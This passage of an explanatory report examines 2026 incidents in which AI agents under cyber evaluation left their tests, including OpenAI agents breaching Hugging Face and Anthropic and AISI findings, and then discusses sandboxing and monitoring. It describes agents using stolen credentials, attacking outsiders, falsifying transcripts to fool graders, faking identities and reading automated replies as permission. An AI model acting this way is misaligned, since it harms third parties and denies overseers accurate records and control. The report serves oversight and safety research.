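Warning signs appeared for two months beforehand. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to that service. An alert on 27 June led staff to the run, but they saw no need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

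From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the same service to get past the controls that kept them off the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used them to get into the company's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, read production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis.

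Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

Hugging Face was a live company that could respond, so the intrusion is better evidence about real targets than a completed run on an undefended range. But it doesn't measure what one agent can do, because hundreds took part. It is also weak evidence of how well Hugging Face's response worked, since a large share of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, before the company locked out the rest. Nobody outside OpenAI has established why those agents stopped.

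### A message board with 1,200 agents

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked under contract to METR. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

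Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

In AISI's incident, later agents mostly picked up accounts that an earlier one had left behind. OpenAI's agents cooperated much more closely. They assigned one another work and developed rules for pausing or vetoing a plan, and one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the results. But the coordination was often poor. For example, one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky proposal.

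The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of its task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to data. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

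### Why the agents went to Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. They did not use these flags because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks with the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how the scorer worked.

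The evidence for this motive comes from the agents' recorded reasoning. The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and tag every reason each agent gave. The model found interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts and interest in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts in 89. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. They also consider the two motives hard to tell apart, since a record of another agent's attempt could reveal both a solution and how it was scored.

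OpenAI instead describes the motive as cheating by finding solutions. The two accounts may partly describe different agents. All 100 agents in the sample joined within about an hour on 11 July, so their transcripts show why later agents joined but not why the first few started searching. The search for Hugging Face credentials began two days earlier with an agent that was seeking a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. There is good evidence that the agents were trying to pass by cheating, but the 60–30 split is much less certain.

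### Six days on site

OpenAI and the investigators originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July. By the end of it, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators took a random sample of messages and tried to trace the 15 about the attack to the agents that wrote them. They could find the writer of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

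The extra visits changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the original two days would have missed this and relied on less than a third of the activity.

To test how complete the larger set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced each, linked another six to specific agents, and could not explain one. They conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity. With the Wilson formula used earlier for completion rates, 99 out of 100 gives a range of about 95% to nearly 100%, and 93 out of 100 gives 86% to 97%. The set was nearly complete, though the sample is a little too small to support "well over 95%" by itself.

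The investigators could read unredacted transcripts, including the raw reasoning, and they spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could no longer access it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they depended on the company to supply what they asked for.

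The investigators also had far too much material to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were two million and a person read 20,000 an hour, one reader would need about 65 working years to finish the whole set. They therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only spot-check.

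GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for the analysis because it had powered the other 5% or so of the agents. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and its analysis failed to make the deception clear. A second copy that reviewed the case suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the action. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them but are not confident that they would have noticed. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to show its transcripts to a competitor's system.

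### What a falsified transcript can still prove

The investigators report that agents had successfully "spoofed" at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. Each of these transcripts misrepresented a command or its result in at least one place. In one test, the agent made the transcript show a different word from the one the command should have returned. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial.

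The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed some cases the investigators knew about from other evidence. It could also have missed a falsification good enough to leave no trace. The investigators argue this is unlikely, because agents with that ability would probably have left some intermediate attempts, and the investigators found none. The argument is reasonable up to 13 July, when their evidence ends. Agents went on to break into more of OpenAI's own systems by 19 July, and the investigators did not see the transcripts from those attacks.

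The agents falsified actions and results, but a search found no attempts to manipulate their recorded reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would check only their actions. Investigators usually treat recorded actions as solid evidence and stated reasoning as doubtful, but in this case the reasoning helped expose the false actions because agents openly discussed their tests. Reasoning might be less revealing in agents that expect someone to read it.

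An evaluator who doubts a transcript needs a record that the agent couldn't change. Suppose the agent at Larkfield Seeds guesses the flag and makes its transcript show that it read the file on the records server. If the records server sends a log of every login to a machine outside the agent's reach, the evaluator can see that the agent never logged in. The message board served a similar purpose at OpenAI. Technical resets had erased parts of some transcripts, but messages that agents posted during those periods survived on the board and revealed the gaps.

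Missing and inexact records were a more common problem than false ones. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and an unknown number broke off early. The transcripts also didn't record when each action occurred, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw the time. The typical error was about 12 seconds where such moments were frequent, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The order of events within a span of minutes could therefore be wrong in places, but the order over several days is much more reliable.

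### Where the two reports differ

The two main accounts are OpenAI's and the joint report by METR and Redwood. According to both, the internal research model drove most of the attack, tasks with no apparent solution pushed agents towards cheating, and agents tried to deceive automated graders but showed little interest in deceiving human reviewers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate investigations, because OpenAI drew on the outside findings, and Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

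The two reports differ on tampering as well as motive. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate log, but neither report specifies whether they do. Wijk and colleagues guess that if OpenAI had used a scoring model, that model would have read the same transcripts they did. Until OpenAI clarifies this, evaluators should assume that an agent can alter at least some of what a reviewer reads.

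The figures for unsolvable tasks are also hard to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which would be roughly 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI found only 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had answered correctly. If the creators are right, models have produced correct answers to at least 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution. Either the estimate is too high or the scorer accepted some answers that models obtained by cheating.

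### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered the models, their instructions, what the models did and why, whether they hid it, how they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed. The agreement excluded the earlier message boards in training and the later break-ins at OpenAI. It also excluded how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

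OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

Some readers objected that work on these terms should not count as independent, because OpenAI chose the questions and the period, controlled the data and could edit the result. The investigators' access to any future incident also depends on OpenAI's goodwill. These critics want something closer to an air-crash investigation, in which the airline does not decide what the investigators may ask.

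The investigators acknowledge part of this problem. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions and consider the exercise an excellent precedent. In OpenAI's favour, it invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate, raised the limits on their use of its model and paid them no fee.

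The investigators' judgements seem independent, since they published findings that are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account. But the investigation's scope was not independent, because OpenAI kept some questions out of it, and the report provides no reassurance about those. The most important is how training produced agents that behaved this way. OpenAI's technical report addresses that question, but outsiders have not checked its answer.

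### METR's proposal and its other reviews

METR had published a more ambitious plan shortly before the investigation began. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would establish what the agents did and whether they would have gone further under other conditions. They would then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's fixes would remove those causes.

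For this, investigators would need to run the models themselves, recreate the situations in which they misbehaved, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. METR would also like experiments in which a developer leaves out part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner. The work done in six days at OpenAI fits the narrower kind, and it answered much of the first part of the plan but almost none of the second.

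METR also bases its case on its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping sandboxes, inventing results or trying to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models and non-public information for the report. It shows that several companies knew of such behaviour before the Hugging Face intrusion. It can't show how common the behaviour is, because it doesn't give the total number of runs, and a company that looks harder for incidents will have more to report.

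In its reviews of Anthropic's incidents and of AISI's July evaluation, METR could test for itself whether an agent would repeat an attack or go further, an opportunity the OpenAI investigation lacked. METR would need the same access to models from those incidents that researchers had when Anthropic did its re-runs and AISI questioned Mythos 5.

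## Why agents went beyond their task, and what simulated tests measured

Developers and investigators have proposed five main explanations for the incidents of 2026. Agents may have wrongly believed that everything they attacked was simulated, or faced tasks they couldn't complete by permitted means. Their instructions often didn't specify what they could do on the internet, and training may have taught them to keep going almost regardless of the consequences. Evaluators had also switched off safeguards that might have stopped them. Several of these explanations can apply to the same run, because an incident requires both an agent that will attack an outsider and a situation that allows it.

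### Anthropic's change of view

Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test set-up, but within two months it also blamed its models. On 30 July, it described its first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model that runs the test. In an alignment failure, the model itself acts against its developer's intentions.

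On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to an operational failure and two alignment failures. The first alignment failure was motivated reasoning. The models may have interpreted signs that they were on the real internet in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was a willingness to take harmful actions for the narrow goal of solving an exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic called these biased reasoning and recklessness. It also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

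The office of US Rep. Casar raised a similar concern in a letter to Anthropic, finding it troubling that Mythos 5 had reasoned its way past its own correct conclusion about publishing the package.

The later diagnosis deserves more weight because it places blame on Anthropic's own product, whereas the earlier one placed most of the blame on a test environment that another company had built. The later diagnosis also draws on experiments in which researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen action, changed what the model had just read, and let it continue many times. If a change makes the model stop more often, the changed detail probably mattered. However, each continuation builds on the agent's earlier behaviour, so the results may overstate how readily a model would start such an attack from scratch.

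### The belief that everything was simulated

This explanation fits Mythos 5 and Anthropic's research model, which both called the real internet a simulation in their reasoning. It fits other cases badly. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, although it usually assumed that the machines it attacked belonged to the exercise. OpenAI's agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope. The evidence about what the agents believed in the July runs at AISI is mixed.

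Even for Mythos 5, the belief seems to have been more a justification than a cause. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from its run separately, and the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. By about the 250th action, the share had fallen to around 15%. If the model had chosen the plan because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, that belief should have been strongest when it made the choice.

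In another test, Anthropic added evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to the plan. The share of continuations in which the model mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, much as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line in the output explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

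Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation suggested that the environment was real. These translations can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats this result as only weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts.

The research model's behaviour depended more on whether it believed the situation was real. When researchers continued the run from the point where the model recognised a real company, it ended the attack within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. This fell to 0% when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and rose to 100% when the researchers started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

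Opus 4.7 was mistaken about having permission to access the company's system. When it was questioned during the attack, 89% of its answers described the company as real and 75% described its access as authorised. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed its behaviour. A notice on the system prohibiting access cut the share of continuations in which the model accessed it from about 69% to 23%, and almost all the remaining activity was reading. An instruction from the operator forbidding access stopped the activity completely.

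### Tasks that were or seemed impossible

Several agents left the exercise after the intended route had failed. The research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, during the run, and the model searched for it. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions on the intended target before it found the real company. The early version of Opus 4.6 had made its target unreachable. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were working on tasks that many of them thought were impossible.

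An experiment with the research model supports this explanation. Anthropic added an instruction that let the model end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the model received this instruction on discovering that its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. When it received the instruction later, while it was already working out whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The model was sometimes willing to give up on finding the flag, and letting it quit early could have prevented the attack.

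Mythos 5 settled on the malicious package plan early in its run, when it thought it had found a promising route to the flag, so the task being impossible doesn't explain that choice.

AISI found that agents also overreached in some of the July runs that did not have the faulty prompt, which made the task look unsolvable, so correcting the prompts would not have prevented every unsanctioned action. Difficulty may have contributed in those runs too, because a solvable task can still look impossible to an agent that has been failing for hours.

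AISI's summary reports that "a number of runs" had the faulty prompt, but not how many of those were among the ten affected runs and how many were among the other 112. Without those counts, a reader can't estimate the fault's effect. If half of each group had the faulty prompt, it probably made little difference. If nine of the ten affected runs had it but only a tenth of the others did, it would be one of the most likely causes.

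### Missing instructions about the internet

AISI also says one cause was that it gave the agents no instructions about internet use. OpenAI points out that AISI's July prompt did name the networks to attack, whereas Anthropic's prompts never specified which systems were in scope.

Anthropic tested the effect of a clear rule by telling Mythos 5, shortly before a harmful action, that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When this reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped 90% of the time. If the model took one turn between the reminder and the harmful action, it stopped 55% of the time, and if it took three turns, it stopped 40% of the time. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction a few turns back.

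This may help explain how an agent loses track of its instructions during a run of a thousand actions. However, a rule that the agent reads before it starts planning may have a more lasting effect than one that interrupts a plan under way.

Missing instructions don't explain why OpenAI's agents attacked a company that they recognised as out of scope. They also can't be enough on their own to make an agent leave the test, because most agents given the same incomplete prompts stayed inside it.

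### Persistence learned in training

If several models face the same situation and only one regularly overreaches, the model itself is probably part of the cause. In July, Mythos 5 overreached in 21% of its runs at AISI, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the other five models.

Anthropic found a similar pattern when it simulated a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs. Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The differences between models are more informative than the rates.

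Biased reasoning alone can't explain these differences. Older models such as Opus 4.6 score worse than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's separate test for biased reasoning, yet Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in only 21% of the simulated exercises. Mythos 5 seems to have been more willing, or better able, to act on its convenient conclusions.

Anthropic has identified a training decision that may have contributed to agents going beyond their task. It built some deliberately impossible training tasks and rewarded the model only for accepting failure on them. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. It released the version trained without them, which its employees found much more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake.

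In a later experiment, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and continued training it on a wider set of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 averages about 4.1. This is good evidence that training can reduce the problem, but it doesn't show that the omitted tasks would have prevented the incident.

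### A model deliberately trained to cheat

Alongside the August post, Anthropic published an experiment on another possible cause, reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward based on its results. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by changing the tests so that a broken program passes.

Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that allowed this kind of cheating. Models had exploited some of them in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be exploited. The researchers then tested the trained model in simulations that drew on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, where another language model made up the result of each action.

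The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and give advice on making bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader. In one simulation, the instructions put all outside targets out of scope, but the model attacked them even after describing them as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

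In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, the trained model attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26% to 52%). None of the eight regular Claude models that Anthropic tested did so.

These results show that training on environments that reward cheating can produce a model that will make such attacks in a simulation. They don't show that such training caused the models' behavior in the real incidents. All 80 environments in the experiment allowed cheating, whereas Anthropic's April review flagged a little over 10% of the environments in its regular training, and some of those were merely broken. The experiment did not test how the effect depends on the amount of cheating.

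The comparisons also leave it unclear how much of the change came from cheating and how much from extra training on difficult tasks. Comparison with a model trained for just as long on 80 sound environments would help separate the two.

The trained model behaved well when there was no clear grader to satisfy. It therefore resembles OpenAI's agents, which spent days studying how the scorer worked, more than Opus 4.7, which was looking for a user's name in a company's database. Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training was the only cause of its own or other companies' incidents. Milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common over the course of its regular training, which also suggests that something else contributed.

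### Safeguards that were switched off

AISI and Anthropic had the cyber classifiers off in these runs, whether or not the agents stayed in scope. The absence of classifiers therefore can't explain why one agent attacked an outsider and another did not, though it helps explain why nothing stopped the attacks.

Anthropic later ran the classifiers from several newer models over the transcripts of its first three incidents. The classifiers would have blocked all three, but they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The evaluation would have ended before the agent could go beyond its task. When Anthropic left the instructions out, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the agents' turns, including many from before the agents reached the internet.

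### What a controlled comparison would vary

The known incidents can't show how much internet access adds to an agent's willingness to overreach. Even a willing agent can't attack a real outsider without a connection, so every such incident involves one. AISI gave its agents open internet access in all 122 July runs, so there are no offline runs of the same evaluation to compare. Nobody has published how many runs in Irregular's environments were connected. At OpenAI, the agents created the connection themselves, so their internet access was partly a result of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

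Comparing the July runs with AISI's offline runs of Zero Energy wouldn't isolate the effect of access either, because the range was different too.

A controlled comparison would need simulated outsiders, so that agents could overreach without harming anyone. At Larkfield Seeds, the evaluator could set up an imitation code-sharing site and an unrelated seed merchant outside the exercise, and then vary four conditions:

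- whether the desktop can reach these outsiders
- whether the prompt limits the agent to the two servers
- whether the records server is running, so that the agent can solve the task
- whether the merchant's website shows strong evidence of being a real business

These conditions have 16 combinations. Running each combination 100 times would give the evaluator 1,600 runs and, for each condition, a comparison between the 800 runs that had it and the 800 that didn't. The results would also show whether conditions interact, for example whether a missing rule matters only when the task is impossible. In the runs without access, attacks on outsiders would always be zero, so the evaluator would have to count attempts to find a way out instead.

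Existing experiments cover parts of this comparison. Anthropic edited transcripts to vary the evidence that targets were real, the stated scope and the opportunity to quit. AISI varied the stated scope in a later test of GPT-6 Astra. None of these experiments varied internet access.

### GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet

AISI designed that test around the supply-chain attacks seen in earlier incidents. The agent received a difficult hacking task in an environment where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the agent also received a summary of earlier failed attempts. Its actions could not reach real systems, because other language models wrote all the results.

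Astra sometimes created fake identities, made harmless contributions to an outside project to gain trust, and then submitted malicious code. It also posted comments from fake accounts disputing correct security reviews.

Two published figures for this behaviour differ considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports it in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%, where a sample is one simulated run rather than a different challenge. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a report that AISI published on 28 September found that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

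Chance can't explain the gap between 12% and 29.2%, because the Wilson interval for 60 in 499 is about 9% to 15%. If the system card also counted incomplete attacks, its figure should be the higher one. The two figures must therefore come from different sets of runs or different conditions. The September figure may cover only scenarios more likely to bring out the behaviour. The system card mentions such a subset when it discusses Astra's reasoning, but neither account confirms that the September figure is based on it.

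Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs behind the September percentages. They would match 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol in 48 runs each, or any multiple of those numbers. With 48 runs each, the uncertainty ranges would be 18–43% for Astra and 2–17% for Sol, so Astra's rate would probably still be higher. Sol's 6.3% should be compared with Astra's 29.2% from the same report, not with the 12% in the system card.

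The 12% figure comes from runs in which the prompt did not mention whether the internet was in or out of bounds. When AISI changed the wording to rule out internet access more explicitly, attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs, or 0.4%. This thirtyfold drop is the best evidence so far that missing instructions contribute to such attacks. But a clear rule is not enough, because at that rate 5,000 runs would still produce about 20 attacks.

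Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the gap between the models could come from Astra being better at hacking. GPT-5.5 might have scored zero only because it couldn't finish an attack. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, which suggests that skill doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Asking permission and going ahead anyway

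Astra often asked the user for permission before acting, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The system card reports that Astra asked in 81% of runs and went ahead after only automated messages in 27%, but it doesn't specify which runs these percentages refer to. If the 27% refers only to runs in which Astra asked, that is about 22% of all runs. Either way, the 27% covers "certain actions" in general, so it isn't a rate of completed attacks.

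Asking before acting is better than not asking, provided the answer affects what the agent does. The automated reply left the decision to the agent, which makes Astra's mistake easier to understand. But even a human user could not have authorised an attack on a stranger's project. According to Punto Informatico, Astra justified the attack by arguing that it was not dangerous or not forbidden.

AISI could learn more by comparing what Astra does after different replies to its question. If Astra stops after a plain "no" but goes ahead after a vague answer, it is looking for ambiguity in its instructions that would let it proceed. If it goes ahead after both, the answer doesn't affect what it does, and an evaluator who counts such questions as caution would overestimate how safe the agent is.

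### OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within scope

In the same system card, OpenAI says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests.

| Behaviour tested | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trying to get round a safety monitor's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
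| Attacking a planted shortcut in very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions from other agents | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Completing a supply-chain attack on a simulated outsider | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

To plant the shortcut, OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, and hid a second flag in the software that runs the test. Sol often attacked that software when it couldn't solve the task. Astra never attacked it, and solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI did not train Astra on such shortcuts, but Astra's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

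OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models. A monitoring model flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. However, it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which would also help in an attack on an outsider.

OpenAI's claim and AISI's result can both be true. In most of OpenAI's tests, something in the environment marked the boundary, such as a refusal or a warning. In AISI's test, the prompt left open whether the agent could use the internet. Astra seems to follow most stated limits, but often acts as if it has permission when no limit is stated. This fits part of OpenAI's own explanation of misbehaviour in coding, which is that models treat actions as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited them.

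The planted shortcut doesn't fit this pattern, because no rule forbade it and Astra still didn't use it. OpenAI had penalised cheating in training, so Astra may have learned to detect cheating on a test more reliably than harm to strangers. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero with two planted services is limited evidence about other tasks.

In its article *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security vendor Socket criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement. OpenAI included the AISI test in the system card, but someone who read only the announcement would have got too favourable a view of the model.

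### Whether a suspected simulation changes behaviour

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results. Astra often questioned whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think that nobody was real, the 29.2% figure would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

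The same doubt applies to OpenAI's favourable results. In the test with the planted shortcut, Astra's reasoning often discussed whether the task was intentionally impossible, and a model may behave well because it suspects a trap. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo therefore doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence about the model.

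One partial remedy is to look only at runs in which the model mentions no suspicion of being tested. OpenAI did this for its replayed coding tasks and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. This doesn't exclude runs in which the model suspected a test without saying so. OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, so the lack of any stated suspicion is weak evidence that Astra had none.

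Anthropic had the same problem when it simulated its incidents. In every run with a severely harmful action, Mythos 5 had said that something around it was fake. In 76% of these runs, it considered the whole environment simulated. In the rest, it believed the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors. No real people were involved, as it had said, so these runs can't show whether it would have spared real people.

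The edited transcripts from the real incidents suggest that the reason agents went beyond their task depends on the model. Strong evidence that the target was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, unless a line in the transcript said so outright. The research model stopped reliably once it accepted that its target was real. Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, but needed to be told that it had no permission. No similar test of Astra against real systems exists, and running one would put outsiders at risk.

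A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation would still be dangerous if it is often wrong. When Anthropic repeatedly replayed the part of the transcript where its research model examined the real internet, the model concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated. Suppose another model makes this mistake equally often, attacks outsiders in 12% of the runs it believes are simulated, and never attacks in runs it believes are real. It would then attack someone in 9% of its runs on the real internet.

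## Preventing, watching for and stopping unsanctioned actions

Evaluators can't yet rely on an agent to recognise a real target, or to stop when it does, so they need other barriers that work even if the agent misbehaves. After its incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one barrier, the configuration of the test environment. It also needed explicit limits in the prompt, a way to verify that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can interrupt a run.

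Suppose the evaluator at Larkfield Seeds is planning several thousand runs with an unreleased model. Most of the work to keep the model inside the test happens before the first run.

### Deciding what the agent may reach

AISI's sandboxing guidelines treat separately which tools the agent gets, how well the sandbox isolates it from the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. A sandbox can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. In July, the separation from the institute's other systems held, but network access was unrestricted. A senior official responsible for the work and a technical lead decide the precautions for each evaluation.

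Case-by-case decisions also go out of date, as AISI's view of internet access did, so an approval would be safer if it expired with each new model.

Anthropic has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block all outside connections by default, except the one to the service through which the agent uses the model. It has also asked them to keep the access keys for that service out of the agent's reach. If a test needs more outside access, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they could reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

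### Substitutes for the live internet

Irregular raises the objection that scenarios without internet access are less realistic, because real attackers rely on it. Evaluators can restore some of that realism without connecting the agent to other people's systems.

A mirrored package store is a copy of a public software registry that the evaluator keeps on the test network. It supplies ordinary tools, which are much of what agents need from the internet, but agents can also use it to escape the test network. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in the internal service that supplied their software packages, and they left messages for one another there. A safer store would hold a fixed set of files, accept no uploads, have no outside connection and be reset before each run. The agent would then have to work without packages too new or too rare to be in the copy.

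Letting an agent reach approved destinations keeps its information current, but each destination is a real system that belongs to somebody else. The evaluator can route requests through a server that allows downloads but blocks logins, uploads and new accounts. Even then, this seems the riskiest of the substitutes when the model is very capable, given how many of the few connections OpenAI permitted turned out to be exploitable.

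Unlike the other two options, simulated websites let an agent publish a malicious package or deceive a maintainer without harming anyone, and the evaluator can still count it. The drawback is that agents notice flaws in the imitation. Anthropic gives the example of messages written by a language model that are meant to come from humans but don't read that way. Simulated sites therefore suit tests of what an agent is willing to do, provided the evaluator treats the measured rates with caution.

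An evaluator who worries that testing on a sealed network understates a model's ability could add a few closely watched runs in which the model can connect only to approved destinations. Ten such runs would reveal a missing tool that blocks every attempt, but they would be too few to measure a difference of five percentage points in the completion rate.

### Checks before the first run

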